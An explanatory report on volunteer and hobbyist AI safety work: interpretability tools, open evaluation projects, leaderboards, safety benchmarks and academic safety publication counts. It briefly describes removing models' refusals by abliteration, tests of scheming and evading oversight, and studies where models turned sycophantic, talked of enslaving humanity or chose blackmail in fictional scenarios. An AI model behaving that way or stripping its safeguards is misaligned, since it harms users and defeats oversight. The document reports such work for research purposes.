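Hobbyists test models a lot, mostly to find out which one works best. The r/LocalLLaMA data include 475 posts in a topic on comparing models and 104 in one on leaderboards. When one member tested how much quantization harms a model, others added their own results for several levels of precision. Members also questioned benchmark scores that looked too good and warned each other about malicious model files. But some members complained that the community put too much work into training models and too little into evaluating them.

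Discussions on Hugging Face follow a similar pattern. *When Models Meet Users* found 22 threads about abnormal outputs such as garbled text, 17 about comparisons between models, 14 about bugs and 7 about reproducing published test results. Only 4 threads concerned bias or moderation, and 2 of those were about moderation policies, which users tended to find too strict.

Users who report garbled text mainly want a model that works, and would probably report the same faults in a model that posed no danger. Their reports count as safety research only under a very literal reading of the definition, because they identify unintended behaviour. Forum members also see little risk in misuse, arguing that there will always be bad actors, whether or not open-weight models are available. This may be one reason moderation comes up so rarely, although neither study counts the moderation models that hobbyists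 build.

Some independent researchers test for side effects of safety removal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen with and without refusals on a forecasting task, and registered the main prediction in advance. Without refusals, both models bet on a rise more often, Gemma by 12.2 percentage points and Qwen by 7.4. Both also used fewer words that express uncertainty. Someone who removes a model's refusals in order to use it for fiction may therefore also get more optimistic advice from it. Hobbyists who already compare quantized models could add a test like this.

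## Who builds the open tools for looking inside models?

Hobbyists who compare quantized models may find that one gives worse answers, but they seldom learn why. Interpretability volunteers look for causes in a model's internal computations. They depend on a few free software projects, most of which have only one or two main developers. Charitable funders, a US government agency and AI companies pay for much of the work.

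### What an interpretability volunteer does

A first project needs only a small model and a laptop or a free online notebook. TransformerLens, a popular library for this kind of work, recommends a set of tutorials to newcomers. One of them studies how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". A volunteer could investigate how the model gets there as follows:

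1. Choose a model. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so it runs on an ordinary processor. It contains 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word to another.
2. Record its activations, the numbers that each component produces as the model reads the sentence. TransformerLens does this with one command. The volunteer also records a second sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John".
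3. Form a hypothesis, for example that one particular head copies the name that appears only once.
4. Intervene. The volunteer runs the second sentence again but replaces that head's output with the output recorded for the first sentence. Researchers call this activation patching.
5. Check the effect by measuring how far the model's preference moves from "John" towards "Mary". Then repeat the test with other heads and many other sentences.

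To measure the preference, the volunteer subtracts the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". For example, if the result were +3 for the first sentence, −3 for the second, and +1 for the second after patching, the head would have restored (1 + 3) / (3 + 3), or about 67%, of the difference between the sentences.

A result like this would be good evidence that the head carries information about the answer. It wouldn't prove that the head copies names, because the head could instead be passing on a name's position or a result from an earlier head. To find out, the volunteer would have to vary the names and their positions separately. Someone studying why a model deceives users can follow the same steps, although deception is much harder to define and measure than a preference between two names.

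### What a sparse autoencoder does

A model's neurons are often harder to interpret than its attention heads, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as legal text and recipes. The usual explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. It takes the activations at one point in the model and rebuilds them as a sum:

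x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations and b is a constant. Each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training makes the sum match x as closely as possible while keeping most of the strengths at zero. For example, Neuronpedia's instructions, republished by Ecosyste.ms, describe an autoencoder for Google's model Gemma 2 2B. The model has 2,304 activations per token at the point where the autoencoder reads them. The autoencoder has about 32,000 features but uses only about 40 at a time. A researcher can read the texts in which a feature is strongest and guess what it represents.

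Making an autoencoder takes much longer than using one. To make one, a newcomer has to run the model on a large body of text, collect the activations, train several versions and work out what thousands of features mean. Someone who shares an autoencoder has already done most of this work. SAELens, a library for training and using autoencoders, can load a finished one with a single command. Neuronpedia has web pages showing the strongest examples of each feature. Generating these pages for one autoencoder takes between 30 minutes and a few hours. With these tools, the newcomer can start by choosing a feature and testing what happens when it is stronger or weaker.

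However, a borrowed autoencoder may work poorly even if it scores well on the usual quality measures. *SAEBench*, a test suite by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others, came with more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The researchers found that better scores on these measures did not reliably lead to better results in practical tasks.

### Projects that depend on one or two people

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. He had found plenty of good free software for running and training models but very little for examining them. He based much of the design on a tool that Anthropic used internally. He has since handed the library to professional software engineers. Bryce Meyer ran it until he had to step back, and Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026.

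Much of the maintainers' work used to be adding new models, because they had to rewrite each type of model inside the library. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the previous version supported about two dozen model families. The new version uses Hugging Face's code for each model and needs only a short adapter to connect to it, so it supports 48 model designs and about 9,000 models. Larson is also building a tool that has Anthropic's Claude draft the adapters. If it works, volunteers, who have often helped add models, will need to spend much less time on this task.

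TransformerLens has run on fairly small grants. In 2025, Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a mentee's on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. A total of $30,000 would have paid for his work through the rest of the year. Nanda paid for two months, and Meyer later reported that he had enough money to develop the library full-time until the end of the year. A commenter on the request counted over 500 public repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta and from the safety groups METR and Apollo Research.

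Snyk's *transformer-lens* page listed 90 contributors to the library in September 2024. The count doesn't show how they divided the work, and there seem to be no published figures on each person's share of the code for any of these interpretability projects. The best evidence that the work is concentrated among a few people is that each project names only one or two main developers.

David Chanin does most of the development of SAELens, which belongs to Decode Research, the small organisation behind Neuronpedia. A donor on Manifund asked Chanin to apply for a grant and then funded the request in full. One departure can noticeably reduce a project's expertise, and the same donor was sorry that Curt, the Decode team member with the most research experience, had left.

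Contributors to model hubs rarely record why they made something, but Bloom and Chanin (2024) say that many contributors to their library, SAELens, want to protect humanity from the risks of AI. They give no numbers, but this is fairly good evidence that much of the work on SAELens counts as safety research.

### From a public game to a research service

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 to try to involve the public. He built a game with pixel art, collectible items and leaderboards. Players looked at text that activated a neuron in GPT-2 small and tried to explain what the neuron responded to, and a language model scored their answers. Lin reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

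Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question. Neuronpedia now lets researchers browse features, search for them and change their strength while a model runs. When Lin published its code in March 2025, the site held more than 60 million features and 50 million explanations. Software presumably wrote nearly all of the explanations, since players could not have kept up even if they were better at the task. A person writing one explanation a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need over 400 years to write 50 million.

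EleutherAI, an open research group, makes Delphi, one of the programs that automate this work. Delphi gives a language model texts in which a feature is active and prompts it to explain what they have in common. It then scores the explanation, typically by testing whether a model can use it to predict where else the feature will be active. Neuronpedia uses Delphi to explain features and score the explanations. Volunteers who once labelled neurons by hand would now be more useful checking automatic labels or improving the programs that write them.

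Neuronpedia still looks for help from people without much experience. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Lin and Chanin describe an Anthropic method that translates a model's activations into English but sometimes produces false explanations. They invite readers to design reliable tests of the method, train versions for other models and write up an unexplained result. These tasks all need more skill than the game did. They ask people not to hand the whole task to an AI agent and send back its answer.

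Neuronpedia has had paid staff for most of its existence. When it announced its move away from crowdsourcing, Lin was working on it full-time, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety, had given it a year of funding. Neuronpedia's current supporters also include Open Philanthropy and Anthropic.

### Universities and companies

Volunteers struggle to study large models because recording and changing activations requires access to a running copy, and many models don't fit on a home computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large models loaded on shared machines. Researchers write an experiment with a library called NNsight, try it on a small model at home and then send the same code to NDIF to run on a large one. Many people can share one copy because each experiment may need it for only a fraction of a second.

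*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) presents the two systems and lists 20 authors. The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the project. That would pay for 150 years of work on TransformerLens at the $5,000 a month Meyer requested, although NDIF also has to pay for a lot of computing. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware, but NDIF reserves the government-funded machines for education and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, so many hobbyists would not qualify.

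Companies release both tools and finished data. In May 2025, Anthropic published software for circuit tracing, which draws a graph of the features that led a model to a particular answer. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph might show features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which lead the model to "Austin". According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), members of the company's fellowship programme led the project and worked with Decode Research.

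People outside Anthropic have kept developing this software. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, report that Michael Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Chanin extended it to work with any model in Hugging Face's standard format. Hanna had helped write the original as an Anthropic fellow, while the other two work mainly on NNsight and SAELens. The same few people contribute to several projects, so adding up each project's contributors would overstate the community's size.

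The same post describes Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection of autoencoders and similar tools for its Gemma 3 models. The collection contains more than 64 million features, roughly as many as all of Neuronpedia held a year earlier. Counting features would therefore make companies look dominant.

A count of releases gives individuals a larger role. Neuronpedia lists 35 releases and names the makers of most of them:

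| Credited to | Releases |
|---|---|
| Named individuals | 15 |
| Companies and Anthropic's fellows | 11 |
| Universities | 5 |
| Other research groups | 2 |
| Authors not named because of peer review | 2 |

The individuals are not necessarily volunteers. Chanin made five of their 15 releases, and Hanna and another Anthropic fellow made another. Of the nine releases that Neuronpedia features most prominently, seven come from Anthropic, its fellows or Google DeepMind. The other two are a Fudan University release and SAEBench, which the site credits to Karvonen and Rager.

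### How these tools compare with mainstream libraries

Far more people seem to download software for running and fine-tuning models than for looking inside them. The table's figures for TransformerLens, SAELens, NNsight, vLLM and PEFT (Hugging Face's library for training adapters) come from DepScope, a service that tracks software packages. They appear to date from spring 2026, though not all from the same week.

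| Library | Main use | Weekly downloads | Compared with TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEFT | Fine-tuning with adapters | 2,323,442 | 120 times |
| vLLM | Running models | 1,306,642 | 68 times |
| TransformerLens | Interpretability | 19,350 | 1 |
| SAELens | Interpretability | 18,241 | 0.9 times |
| NNsight | Interpretability | 6,807 | 0.4 times |

The difference in users is probably smaller than the difference in downloads, because automated downloads inflate these counts, probably more for vLLM and PEFT than for research tools. But even if 90% of PEFT's downloads were automated and none of TransformerLens's were, PEFT would still have 12 times as many downloads by people.

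The interpretability download figures also overlap, because installing SAELens normally installs TransformerLens too. Up to 94% of TransformerLens's downloads could come from people who wanted SAELens, so adding the two figures together would count many installations twice.

Downloads of SAELens more than quadrupled in a year, from a small base. Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* page recorded 16,800 a month in spring 2025, and the weekly figure a year later is equivalent to about 78,000 a month. The increase could reflect more researchers, more automated installations or both.

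Mainstream libraries also seem to attract a much broader group of contributors. According to the Linux Foundation's *vLLM* page, the project's contributors come from 5,497 organisations. That number is high enough that it may include people who only reported a bug, and it isn't directly comparable with TransformerLens's 90 individual contributors in 2024. Still, companies that run vLLM in their products have a commercial reason to fix it, and few users of an interpretability library have a similar reason.

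Some work on mainstream software eventually helps interpretability. In August 2026, Neuronpedia released an engine built on vLLM that can record and change activations while a model runs. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that the engine processes text over 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard library on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open-weight model. The people who made vLLM faster mostly wanted cheaper chatbots, but their work also makes experiments on large models more practical.

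### How much of this is volunteer work?

Funded people do most of the visible core work. Lin has worked on Neuronpedia full-time, Meyer and Chanin received grants, NDIF has a government grant, and companies pay their own research teams. Volunteers appear to do more of the supporting work, such as reporting bugs, adding models, answering questions and sharing autoencoders. Nobody has published how many hours either group spends, and it is unclear whether Larson or most of TransformerLens's other contributors get paid.

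Some developers who are paid by funders also donate part of their time. Meyer had worked as a software engineer for almost 15 years and asked for $5,000 a month, probably well below what a US technology company would have paid. A commenter on his grant request noted that he also volunteered to answer questions on the project's chat service.

The core of the field also depends unusually heavily on a few donors. Nanda, who created TransformerLens, suggested that Meyer apply for funding and then provided some of it. On another Manifund page, he encouraged Decode Research to request money for computing Neuronpedia's feature pages and said he expected to fund at least part of the request. If a few such donors lost interest, volunteers might maintain the existing software but would probably struggle to keep up with new models.

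Volunteers have more freedom when they use the tools for research. Nanda argues that people can investigate many important open questions with a small model and little computing power. But some questions concern abilities that only larger models have. Goodfire, an interpretability company, recently collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in a single overnight run that few volunteers could afford.

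### Uses beyond safety

People who find the part of a model responsible for a behaviour may also be able to change that behaviour. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* presents an application that lets people create and edit pictures by directly changing an image model's activations. Goodfire also released the autoencoder that the application uses. OpenInterp, a small open project that shares autoencoders, plans to build tools for editing a model's features and exporting the changed model.

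Interpretability research has also made it easier to remove models' safeguards. In 2024, researchers found that refusals in many chat models depend largely on a single direction in the activations. Hobbyists used this finding to develop abliteration, which removes refusals by stopping the model from using that direction. It requires much less computing power than fine-tuning on thousands of examples.

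Other uses have little to do with products or safety. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract, suggests that neuroscientists could use language models as stand-ins for brains, because they can record and alter every part of a model, which they can't do with a living brain.

One reason not to count all interpretability as safety research is that much of what a company learns from it could simply make its products better. Goodfire, for example, which has raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, says in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that it wants to change how people design models as well as how they understand them.

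Supporters of this work reply that changing a model is often the purpose of safety research. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a summary of an interview with Goodfire's Eric Ho, warns that ordinary fine-tuning can have unexpected effects. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code began to talk about enslaving humanity. Finding the internal cause might make it possible to correct the problem without introducing new faults. Goodfire sells tools for finding such causes, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument has some independent support. Chanin and colleagues describe a version of Meta's Llama 70B in which researchers limited how far the activations could drift from the model's usual assistant character. It gave fewer harmful and flattering responses, although they note that users can still break it.

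It is also uncertain how much sparse autoencoders help people control models. AxBench, a benchmark for steering, found that simple methods worked better than sparse autoencoders. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) recounts that a later paper replied that autoencoders can outperform those methods. If the AxBench result holds more generally, shared autoencoders do little to help people steer a model, whether to improve a product or to make it safer, and are mainly useful for finding out what the model is doing.

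Classified by intent, most of SAELens is safety research and Goodfire's picture editor is capability tinkering. NNsight serves more than one purpose, since a neuroscientist, a safety researcher and someone removing a model's refusals could all use the same function.

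## What do open evaluation projects test, and who runs them?

Evaluators judge a model by what it does, without looking inside it as interpretability researchers do. Most public tests measure capability. Volunteers do some of the work, but paid staff run the main projects.

### How a shared evaluation works

Two people who test the same model on the same questions can get very different scores. Evaluators have reported both 63.7% and 48.8% for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to differences in the evaluation software.

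EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is free software that runs a test in the same way on every model. A typical test works like this:

1. The task is a set of questions with known answers, such as "Which of these conducts electricity best: glass, copper, wood or rubber?"
2. The prompt format determines what the model sees. One common format lists the options with letters. Another, called cloze, shows only the question.
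3. The scoring rule turns the model's response into a mark. With lettered options, the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D, and marks the answer correct if B has the highest. In the cloze format, it compares the probabilities of the words "glass", "copper" and so on.
4. The software repeats this for every question and reports the percentage correct.

A test's format can affect the score as much as the choice of model. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares five models' scores on a set of school science questions in the cloze format and with lettered options. Mistral's model Mixtral scored 57% in the cloze format and 81% with lettered options. Falcon-7B fell from 40% to 26%, about what it would get by guessing among four options. The harness has a default format for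 each test, so people who keep the defaults can compare their results.

Multiple-choice questions are popular because free-form answers are hard to grade. A model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, and the best tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. But a multiple-choice test can't show whether an AI agent would help someone commit fraud.

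The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, offers a free evaluation framework called Inspect, which can also run tests in which a model acts as an agent. In one of these tests, AgentHarm, the agent receives tools and instructions to carry out harmful tasks that take several steps. A second language model then checks how much of each task the agent completed.

### What the tests measure

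The harness's developers leave the choice of tests to its users. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* is a more selective collection, which listed 109 tests in June 2026. The table sorts them by their short descriptions instead of by the site's own categories.

| Class | Rule | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A better score means that the model is more able at ordinary tasks | 71 | 65% |
| Safety | The score shows whether the model behaves harmfully, resists attacks or refuses the right requests | 17 | 16% |
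| Mixed | The test measures a skill with harmful uses, or its score depends on both safe behaviour and ability | 21 | 19% |

All ten cybersecurity tests count as mixed, because the same skills help attackers and defenders. Four of the six tests that the site lists under "scheming" also count as mixed, because they measure abilities, such as getting around oversight, that a model might never use. A set of personality tests counts as mixed because it fits none of the classes well. Even if every mixed test counted as safety, capability tests would make up almost two-thirds of the collection.

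The maintainers would probably object to this way of counting. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire describes the whole collection, including its coding and mathematics tests, as a resource for safety research. Arcadia Impact, which manages the collection, says that capability tests help researchers check unusual results. For example, a coding test can help show whether a model that doesn't produce malware when asked is refusing to write it or is unable to. Nearly all of Inspect Evals is therefore safety research if judged by its maintainers' intent, but most of its tests would be just as useful to someone choosing a coding assistant.

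### Who writes and maintains the tests

University and company researchers design most of the well-known benchmarks. Contributors to Inspect Evals mainly adapt these benchmarks so that anyone can run them with Inspect. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) explain how they organised volunteers for this work at Arcadia Impact.

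Each group of volunteers worked for five weeks, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. A volunteer first wrote a plan for adapting a benchmark, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. The volunteer then wrote the code, and a partner tested it on part of the data. Finally, the scores had to come within 5% of the published ones, but they often didn't because researchers seldom publish every setting they used. To limit costs, volunteers could test a random sample that cost no more than $100 or covered 10–20% of the questions.

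Volunteers did this skilled and fairly tedious work, while UK AISI funded the development and maintenance and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supported the coordination of the volunteers. The collection grew from just over 70 tests in mid-2025 to 109 a year later.

The collection is still active. The November 2026 release, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), invites contributors to add tests to a registry.

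The harness depends on a similar mixture of people. Its 2024 paper has 30 authors, ten of whom list EleutherAI as an affiliation, including all three lead authors. Most of the others worked at universities or at companies such as Amazon and HubSpot. EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, and its chat server doesn't strongly separate the two groups.

Every Eval Ever, a newer project, collects results instead of tests. Anyone can submit evaluation results to its public store in a standard format. By May 2026 it held over 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating these evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They offer co-authorship to people who make significant contributions, and only two of the 48 co-authors list themselves as independent, so people with jobs in universities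 and companies probably did most of the work.

Five companies made 23 of the 24 AI systems with the most stored results, and OpenAI's GPT models dominate. Hobbyists' derivative models are tested much less.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

For two years, hobbyists could have their derivative models tested for free on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company started the leaderboard after one of its teams found it nearly impossible to reproduce other developers' published scores. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, later tested 500 popular models that classify the sentiment of a text and found that about 88% of the models' authors had overstated their performance.

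Anyone could submit an open model to the leaderboard. Hugging Face tested each model with EleutherAI's harness, using spare capacity on the company's research computers, and published its rank. More than 2 million people visited in ten months, and about 300,000 a month used the site or took part in discussions. Fourrier, who led the work, puts the total at 11,000 models tested over two years.

The ranking gave hobbyists a goal. When it closed, a user called Quazim0t0 thanked the team for the "incentive and information to make better models" and fondly remembered reaching 112th place. Hugging Face ran the tests, while hobbyists worked mainly on raising their scores, so their work was capability tinkering rather than evaluation.

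Some ways of raising the score did little to improve the model. Merging was attractive because it needs no further training, so one person could make many variants and submit them all. Suppose 20 merges are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best will score about 1.9 points above the average, and its maker may mistake that gap for a real improvement. Hugging Face found that some top models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. Many of the models it tested had few users.

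Other models were trained on benchmark answers, because some popular fine-tuning datasets included questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common falsehoods. TruthfulQA was the closest thing to a safety test on the leaderboard, and a model that had memorised its answers could rise in the ranking without becoming more truthful.

Critics said the leaderboard misled open-source developers. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* replied that the developers were still making real progress. Both could be true, since a ranking can encourage useful work on many models while its top places go to people who have learned to exploit it.

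Hugging Face tried to fix the problems in 2024. It replaced the tests, including TruthfulQA, with six harder ones, let users vote on which models to test first and highlighted models that people actually used. All six measured capability, in areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions.

The company also changed how it combined scores, to give no credit for guessing:

adjusted score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

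Hugging Face gives the example of two models that take a written test and a test with two options per question. Model A scores 0 and 52, and model B scores 10 and 40, so A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But guessing would earn 50 on the second test, so A's adjusted score there is only 4, and B's is 0 because it did worse than guessing. After the adjustment, B has the higher average, 5 to 2.

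Scoring errors persisted into February 2025, when Hugging Face found that its software had rejected some correct mathematics answers because of their formatting. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the company rescored 3,751 submissions and that some models moved more than 200 places in the rankings. Anyone who had chosen between two merges by rank might have chosen the wrong one.

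Hugging Face closed the leaderboard the following month. Announcing the closure, staff member burtenshaw gave no detailed reason but welcomed a future in which "we share the load" instead of relying on one company to test every model. The cost of testing and the ease of exploiting fixed questions probably contributed. One hobbyist replied angrily that people could no longer compare their own models with others, and that the suggested alternatives mostly ranked models from large providers.

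### What replaced it

Hugging Face launched a replacement, Community Evals, in February 2026. Each benchmark has its own leaderboard on its dataset page, instead of contributing to one overall ranking. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* explains that the benchmark's owner publishes instructions for running it, in a format based on Inspect's. Anyone can then submit a score for any model, with a link to the evidence. A "verified" badge marks scores from tests run with Inspect on Hugging Face's computing service.

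The new system makes it easier to publish a result but doesn't provide the free testing that attracted hobbyists to the old one, so someone has to run each test or find a published score. The new system could suit safety researchers better, because they can add a poor result to the page of someone else's model. However, InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the model's author can close the submission or hide the result.

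The first three benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, are difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies results from Every Eval Ever to Community Evals. The tool supports only these three benchmarks and GSM8K, so none of the results it copies come from tests of harmful behaviour.

Users also run their own leaderboards on Hugging Face. *Hug Contributors Leaderboard*, a page with one user's collection, lists leaderboards for code, Korean, speech recognition and image generation. It also lists an "Uncensored General Intelligence Leaderboard", where people who remove models' refusals can compete for a public ranking.

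### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and finds that the number of new ones rose sharply until 2023, then fell over the next two years. A rising score on a safety benchmark may only mean that models have become more capable.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this possibility. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, then combined each model's scores into one number:

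c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's score on one benchmark, adjusted so that all benchmarks have the same average and spread. The researchers chose the weights w using principal component analysis, which makes c vary as much as possible between models. The resulting c captured about 71% of the variation in all the scores.

They then ranked the models by c and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, 0% that the rankings are unrelated, and −100% that the order is reversed.

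| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
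| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The top five correlations are very high. The capability score c captures 71% of the variation, so a typical capability benchmark should correlate with it at about 84%, since 0.84 squared is about 0.71. TruthfulQA's correlation was 81%, so it tracked capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test. A gain on TruthfulQA is therefore weaker evidence that interpretability makes models safer.

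On the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, more capable models tended to be more sycophantic and to behave less ethically in the games, so developers can't expect these problems to disappear as models improve.

Small differences in a test can greatly change how closely its scores track capability. BBQ also has questions that include enough information to answer them, and scores on those had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind nonetheless reported them as a measure of safety. Two ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, applied to the same questions, had correlations with accuracy of 20.1% and 95.5%.

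A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. More capable models might be safer in some respects, and an accurate test would show this. A correlation across different models is also little help in interpreting a change to one model. If a researcher fine-tunes a model and its TruthfulQA score rises while its other scores stay the same, greater general capability is an unlikely explanation. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the confidence score with the 95.5% correlation, which they consider misleading for comparing models but potentially useful for comparing methods on a single model. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

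Later work supports their main concern, but its results depend on the scoring method and the number of models tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is safe. A score that weighted safe and unsafe records equally had a 71% correlation with MMLU, but the share of safe records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 16%. The second correlation was 85% for the first nine models tested, so studies with few models can be badly misleading.

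R-Judge's official score also has a serious flaw. A program that answers "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

AgentHarm may have the opposite problem from TruthfulQA, because a model can look safe by being incompetent. The benchmark's safety score falls as the agent completes more of a harmful task, whether or not the agent refuses. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score and the second-lowest score on GPQA. Wang and colleagues didn't find that weaker models generally do better on AgentHarm, but a high score there needs to be read alongside a capability test, which is a practical reason for the mixture of tests in Inspect Evals.

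Evidence so far also supports the finding that some risks grow with capability. In the same study, more knowledgeable models were more likely to choose to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44% between knowledge and safe behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 benchmarks, describes similar evidence from several other tests as preliminary.

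*Safety, or Just Capability?* lists all five of its authors as independent researchers. They used public benchmarks and paid services that run models, so people without a university post or a laboratory can do this kind of safety research. But the research also took careful statistical work, and most of the hobbyists who submitted merged models to a leaderboard would need new skills for that.

Volunteers could also look for problems that existing tests miss. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for known risks in predetermined ways. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. They recommend that benchmark developers accept reports of failures from outsiders, check them, add them to later versions of the test and credit the finders.

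## How much academic work goes to safety?

University researchers design many of the tests that volunteers run, but safety is a small part of what they publish. About 6% of papers at the main AI conferences in 2025 concerned safety, narrowly defined. Other studies give shares from 2% to 12%, because they count different papers and define safety differently.

### Growth at the main conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by main focus into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. Safety meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A second model then removed papers that mentioned safety only in passing.

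The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the growth came after 2023, with the count rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024. Ethics papers, which cover harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the count into 2026. It covers 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the conferences in Silva and Oduro's data. In 2025, 744 of 12,249 papers (6.1%) were about safety, and in 2026, 999 of 11,979 were (8.3%). The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, but the three conferences usually have similar shares of safety papers.

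The two results for 2025 agree closely, but they aren't independent. Both projects used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sorted papers into nearly identical classes and read many of the same abstracts.

Company researchers also publish at these conferences, so the counts include some industry work. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers in the LessWrong data, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together they contributed to at most 232, or about 10%.

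Most of the recent growth seems to come from people outside the established safety field. The LessWrong project searched each paper for links to a list of safety organisations, AI companies, training programmes and funders. It found such links in 5 of 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of 954 (16%) from 2026. The search probably missed some links, but grants from specialist safety funders are unlikely to explain most of the increase directly.

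### Why other studies get different shares

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared six leading American universities with five AI companies. It counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided the credit for each among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at Stanford, Stanford got credit for half a paper.

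By this measure, 438 of the universities' 3,578 papers (12%) concerned safety and reliability, compared with 255 of the companies' 1,527 (17%). Dividing by the totals in one of the study's tables gives 14% and 20% instead, because those totals leave out safety papers. Companies keep some of their research private, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much safety work each group does.

The lowest estimates come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research in English.

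ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, suggest a slightly higher share, just under 3%. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles by American authors, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles in total.

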